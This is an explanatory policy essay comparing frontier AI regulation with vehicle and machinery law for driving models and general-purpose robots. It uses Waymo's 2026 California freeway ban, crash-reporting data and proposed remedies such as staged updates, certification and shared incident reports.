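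Frontier rules address particular kinds of harm. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A driving model that brakes too late does not meet this second condition.

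A robot model that kept its base model's general abilities might help a hacker with malware. But the base model would help just as much, and anyone can download many of the base models that robotics companies use, so the hacker would have no reason to get that help from a robot.

A better argument for the second premise is that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one mistake can hurt people in many places at once. Waymo estimates that human drivers on city streets in its service areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A million privately owned cars with software as safe as those drivers, each driving 30 miles a day, would have about 113 injury crashes a day. An update that doubled the rate would add 113 a day, or nearly 800 a week, until someone noticed.

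Waymo's own fleet is much smaller, at 4,488 cars according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. If each car averaged 150 miles a day, doubling Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would add about one injury crash every two days.

A bad update to a large enough fleet could do as much harm as some of the events that worry legislators writing frontier AI rules. But the harm would come from ordinary driving errors, which vehicle regulators already deal with.

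### The duties compared

| Duty | Frontier rules | US vehicle law | EU vehicle approval | EU machinery law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | EU: developers must evaluate systemic-risk models. States: large developers publish and follow their own frameworks | The maker certifies its own vehicle; California also requires road tests and a safety case from Level 3 | An authority approves the vehicle type after tests | The maker assesses most machines; from January 2027 an outside body checks some learning safety functions |
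| Outside access | The European Commission can demand access to a model | NHTSA and California's DMV can demand information | The authority examines the vehicle and its documents | Authorities can ask for the technical file |
| Security of model weights | A duty for EU systemic-risk models; California's large developers must publish their approach | No specific duty | Cybersecurity rules for the vehicle, but no specific duty for weights | Protection of safety controls against tampering, but not against theft |
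| Incident reports | Serious incidents, to the Commission or the state | Certain crashes, to NHTSA; more under a California permit | Serious risks, to the approval authority | Dangerous machines, to national authorities |
| Power to halt | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; the states can seek fines | NHTSA can order recalls; the DMV can restrict or suspend permits | Authorities can withdraw approval and order recalls | Authorities can ban or withdraw a product |

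Vehicle law is weaker than frontier rules on the security of model weights. This doesn't matter much for a model that outputs only a driving path. A thief could use the stolen weights to copy a competitor's driving or to find situations in which the model fails, but not to design a weapon.

US federal vehicle standards cover brakes, mirrors and crash protection, but they include no test of how well software drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. This work is at an early stage, and the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule that would start by asking the public how to assess these systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expects eventually to choose driving skills that companies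 must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. The agency is further along with its plan to drop old requirements, such as the one for brake pedals, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

For now, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving either automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, so a company can't avoid the order entirely by classifying its system as Level 2. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA seeks to reinstate its approval to collect these reports for another three years.

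The crash reports are difficult to use. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed the reports from 2021 to 2024 for *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They removed hundreds of redundant records, and incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Companies also don't have to report how many miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies.

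California does more before deployment. Under rules the state approved in April, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that emergency officials can tell a company to get its fleet out of an area within two minutes. The state can also take permits away. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its permits for both deployment and driverless testing.

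In Europe, the main check comes before sale, and many of its technical requirements come from UN regulations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks, and Regulation 156 requires them to control software updates. The UN's forum for vehicle rules was due to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would rely on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring on the road. Even if approved then, it could not take effect before early 2027.

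The law on robots is less developed, and the AI requirements that the EU promised when it moved machinery to Section B aren't due until 2028. One rule in the Machinery Regulation is stricter than anything in frontier law. Perlo and colleagues point out that a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule makes sense for a welding arm, but it is unclear how it applies to a humanoid that does any household chore. The rule forbids almost nothing if the defined task is "housework", but if the task is a list of chores, the robot breaks the rule whenever it does something useful that isn't listed.

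### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026, a vehicle regulator banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways within a week of the incidents that prompted it. No definition in frontier AI rules clearly covers the neural network in those cars, so the ban is a good test of what product-safety law can do alone.

The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

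California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways by changing the company's deployment permit, Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides everywhere else.

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes and still has no permanent remedy, so Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

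Frontier rules probably could not have worked faster. California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53 but can't take a car off the road. Tests for hacking or bioweapons would not have revealed any fault in the software.

But regulators look much slower if we count from May. The DMV said that similar incidents had happened on 18 May, almost six months before the ban. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers an earlier recall, in June, after cars had driven past signs closing freeway ramps. That recall evidently didn't solve the problem, because the recall documents that Rivers describes list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, two days before the ban.

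Claims Journal also describes an NHTSA investigation, covering nearly 3,000 Waymo cars, into illegal driving past stopped school buses. The agency is asking whether a software update in late 2025 fixed the problem, since the cars committed most of the known violations later. NHTSA can make a company fix a fault, but a repaired neural network is much harder to check than a new brake hose.

Waymo's cars still have a very good injury record. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023. The independent IIHS study covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. That reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and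 in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

These figures don't show that Waymo is safe on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeway driving. They also wouldn't reflect the closed-lane incidents, because the company says none of them caused a collision. A car can be safer than a human driver overall and still drive dangerously around road workers. The DMV acted on this problem before anyone was hurt, as one would want a regulator to do, even if it could have acted in May.

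### What vehicle and machinery law can miss

Companies in the United States can generally send new driving software to a whole fleet without NHTSA's approval. They can send a fix just as quickly, but only after someone notices the fault. A simple precaution is to update a few cars first. In the earlier example of a million cars, suppose the company updated only 10,000 for the first two weeks. Those cars would drive 4.2 million miles and have about 16 injury crashes at the old rate, or 32 at the doubled rate. The company would probably notice, and the update would have caused about 16 extra crashes instead of nearly 1,600. Vehicle regulators could require this kind of test without information about training compute.

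Remote takeover is different because the attacker wants the cars to crash, so a good safety record offers no protection. European carmakers have to manage this risk under Regulation 155, while NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance for carmakers is voluntary. California's two-minute rule could give hackers another target, since a company needs some way to redirect its whole fleet quickly. Frontier rules don't make cars harder to hack, but they help by making developers test whether a general model is capable of hacking.

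Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for robots that take spoken or written instructions than for path-only cars, which take few instructions beyond a destination. These robots inherit weaknesses from their language models, so someone may be able to get one to ignore its safety training through the instructions they give it. Machinery law makes manufacturers consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a guard, but an owner who orders a robot to attack a neighbour is mostly a matter for criminal law, which deals with the owner afterwards. Outsiders could help by trying to make the robot do something dangerous before it goes on sale. This is close to the adversarial testing in frontier rules, but it makes little sense for a path-only car.

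The most plausible gap in vehicle and machinery law is in how it covers a general model that guides many kinds of machine. Suppose one model runs hospital delivery carts, forklifts and sidewalk delivery robots, and often mistakes glass doors for open space. A hospital replaces a door, a factory inspector investigates a forklift, and a city gets a complaint about a delivery robot. Each manufacturer could fix its own machine by adding a sensor, and nobody would have much reason to look for a shared cause. The model's developer could spot the pattern, but only if its customers reported the accidents.

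The EU's duty to report deaths and serious harm caused by systemic-risk models wouldn't cover a series of broken doors and near misses, or accidents caused by a smaller model.

### Two broader critiques of existing policy

Perlo et al. and Liu both argue that existing policy is inadequate for embodied AI. Their evidence supports reform but gives little reason to extend frontier rules.

Perlo and colleagues compiled 12 risks from research on robotics and AI and reviewed laws and standards in the United States, the EU and the UK. They rated how well existing policies cover each risk for three technologies related to embodied AI. They didn't rate embodied AI itself, so readers have to infer from these ratings how well policies cover it.

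| Risk | Classic robots | Autonomous vehicles | Virtual agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or accidental physical harm | At least partial | At least partial | At least partial |
| Privacy violations | At least partial | At least partial | At least partial |
| Misinformation | At least partial | Significant lack | At least partial |
| Labour displacement, inequality, concentration of power | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |
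| Bias, accountability, trust | At least partial | At least partial | At least partial |
| Human attachment to AI, transformation of society | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |

The table shows at least some policy on physical harm for all three technologies. It shows the least on economic and social risks, which frontier rules mostly leave out too. Applying SB 53 to a warehouse robot, for example, would not help the worker it replaces. The ratings are the team's own judgement, and a "partial" rating can hide large gaps.

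The team's specific criticisms are more useful. They doubt that laboratories accustomed to testing materials and locks can judge a robot that moves freely around a home, and they find few good benchmarks for such robots. They also criticise vague and conflicting requirements for keeping records after an accident. In 2025, when they wrote, the Machinery Regulation required certain safety data to be kept for a year, while the AI Act required logs to be kept for at least six months. Because machinery has moved to Section B, the European Commission can now set a single period for robots.

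Liu argues that the main danger of embodied AI is delay: governments notice the effects of robots late, their institutions respond late, and help reaches affected workers late. For example, mobile robots might take over transport inside a warehouse while people keep picking and packing. Nobody would lose a job at first, so employment statistics would not change, even though the work and the hours might have changed a lot.

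Liu would make large users of robots report where they deploy the robots and how the work changes. A review might begin if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu presents these numbers only as an illustration and concedes that there is still little direct evidence about the deployment of robots that run on general models.

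One part of Liu's argument does apply to frontier oversight. The company that controls a robot's behaviour may be a model developer far from the factory where someone gets hurt. Liu wants each company in the supply chain to have duties in proportion to what it controls, and wants records that link each model version to the machines and sites that use it. These records would help investigators find the cause of the glass-door accidents.

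One argument for relying on sector regulators is that they know more about their machines and have more power over them. California's DMV understands construction zones and can ban a fleet from freeways. A general AI regulator would have to learn about roads, factories and hospitals, and might still have weaker powers.

This reply is convincing for cars, but less so for a humanoid robot that cleans a house in the morning and helps in a shop in the afternoon, because it isn't clear which regulator would be in charge. Even a very good road regulator has no particular reason to know that a forklift uses the same base model as a car. So sector regulators should probably keep the power to act, but they need information from outside their sector.

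Perlo and colleagues also want the law to specify who is responsible when a machine drives itself. They cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an authorised company legally liable while the car is in self-driving mode. This approach could work alongside Liu's plan to divide duties among many companies, although the two seem to conflict. The injured person would claim against one company, and the others would have to provide the records that show what went wrong.

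### Possible remedies

Applying today's frontier duties unchanged to driving models would achieve very little. A developer would have to test whether a network that outputs only a driving path could help someone make bioweapons, and guard it against theft, though a thief could do little with it. The changes below are more targeted.

The simplest option is a lower compute threshold for models that act physically, like the 2023 US threshold for biology models. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover about a third of the robot models on Epoch AI's list, if the compute used to train their base models counts, but none of the driving models in Waymo's scaling study. Regulators could apply the test easily, but start-ups and university laboratories would face paperwork because of compute that another company had used to train the base model. The comparison with biology also fails, because driving models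 trained with more compute tend to crash less.

Regulators could instead designate models by capability, such as the ability to control several kinds of machine without further training. This would target the general models that sector regulators are most likely to overlook. The European Commission can already designate general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, so it would mainly need criteria for physical skills. Testing on real robots would be slow and expensive, and without good benchmarks a developer couldn't predict whether its model would qualify. Until the tests improved, designation would be easier to defend if it brought only light duties, such as telling customers about known faults.

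For cars, regulators could classify a system by what it does, not by what its maker intends. A feature that handles a whole city trip would need a permit even if the maker told the driver to supervise. Tesla's classification of its city-driving feature would matter much less. But permit rules fit privately owned cars poorly, and an official "automated" label could make drivers supervise less well. IIHS notes that supervising is tiring and that many drivers already trust partial automation too much. It would be safer to keep the driver's legal role unchanged and require the same safety reports for any system that does the same driving. NHTSA's crash order already partly does this.

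Perlo and colleagues favour certification before sale, with requirements that depend on the machine and where it will work. The delay could do a lot of harm if the machine is safer than what it replaces. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers. If certification delayed 100 million miles of this driving, and passengers instead rode with average human drivers on similar streets, there would be roughly 310 more injury crashes.

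A certificate might also provide very little evidence of safety. An average human driver would have only about 0.19 injury crashes over California's 50,000 miles of testing per stage. The chance of having none is *e*^(−0.19), or 83%. A system with five times the human rate would still have a 39% chance of finishing without an injury crash. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence, and a later update to the system could make it out of date.

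Certification is more attractive for household humanoids than for self-driving cars. No household humanoid has a safety record like Waymo's, so there is much less evidence that delaying them would cause injuries, and a robot near small children could do serious harm in its first week. The authorities would still need a laboratory able to test one.

Shared incident reports seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. Carmakers, robot makers and large users would report serious accidents and some near misses, naming the base model and its version each time. Regulators for roads, workplaces and medical devices could then search the same records. Companies would have to reveal which models they buy, so the records would need some confidentiality. The most serious difficulty is that raw counts can make a company look worse because it reports more honestly or has more machines in use. IIHS ran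 into this problem with cars, and the solution is to require companies to report miles or operating hours along with incidents. Near misses also need a clear definition, or trivial reports will make the important ones hard to find. They still belong in the system, because a database limited to crashes would have contained none of Waymo's closed-lane incidents.
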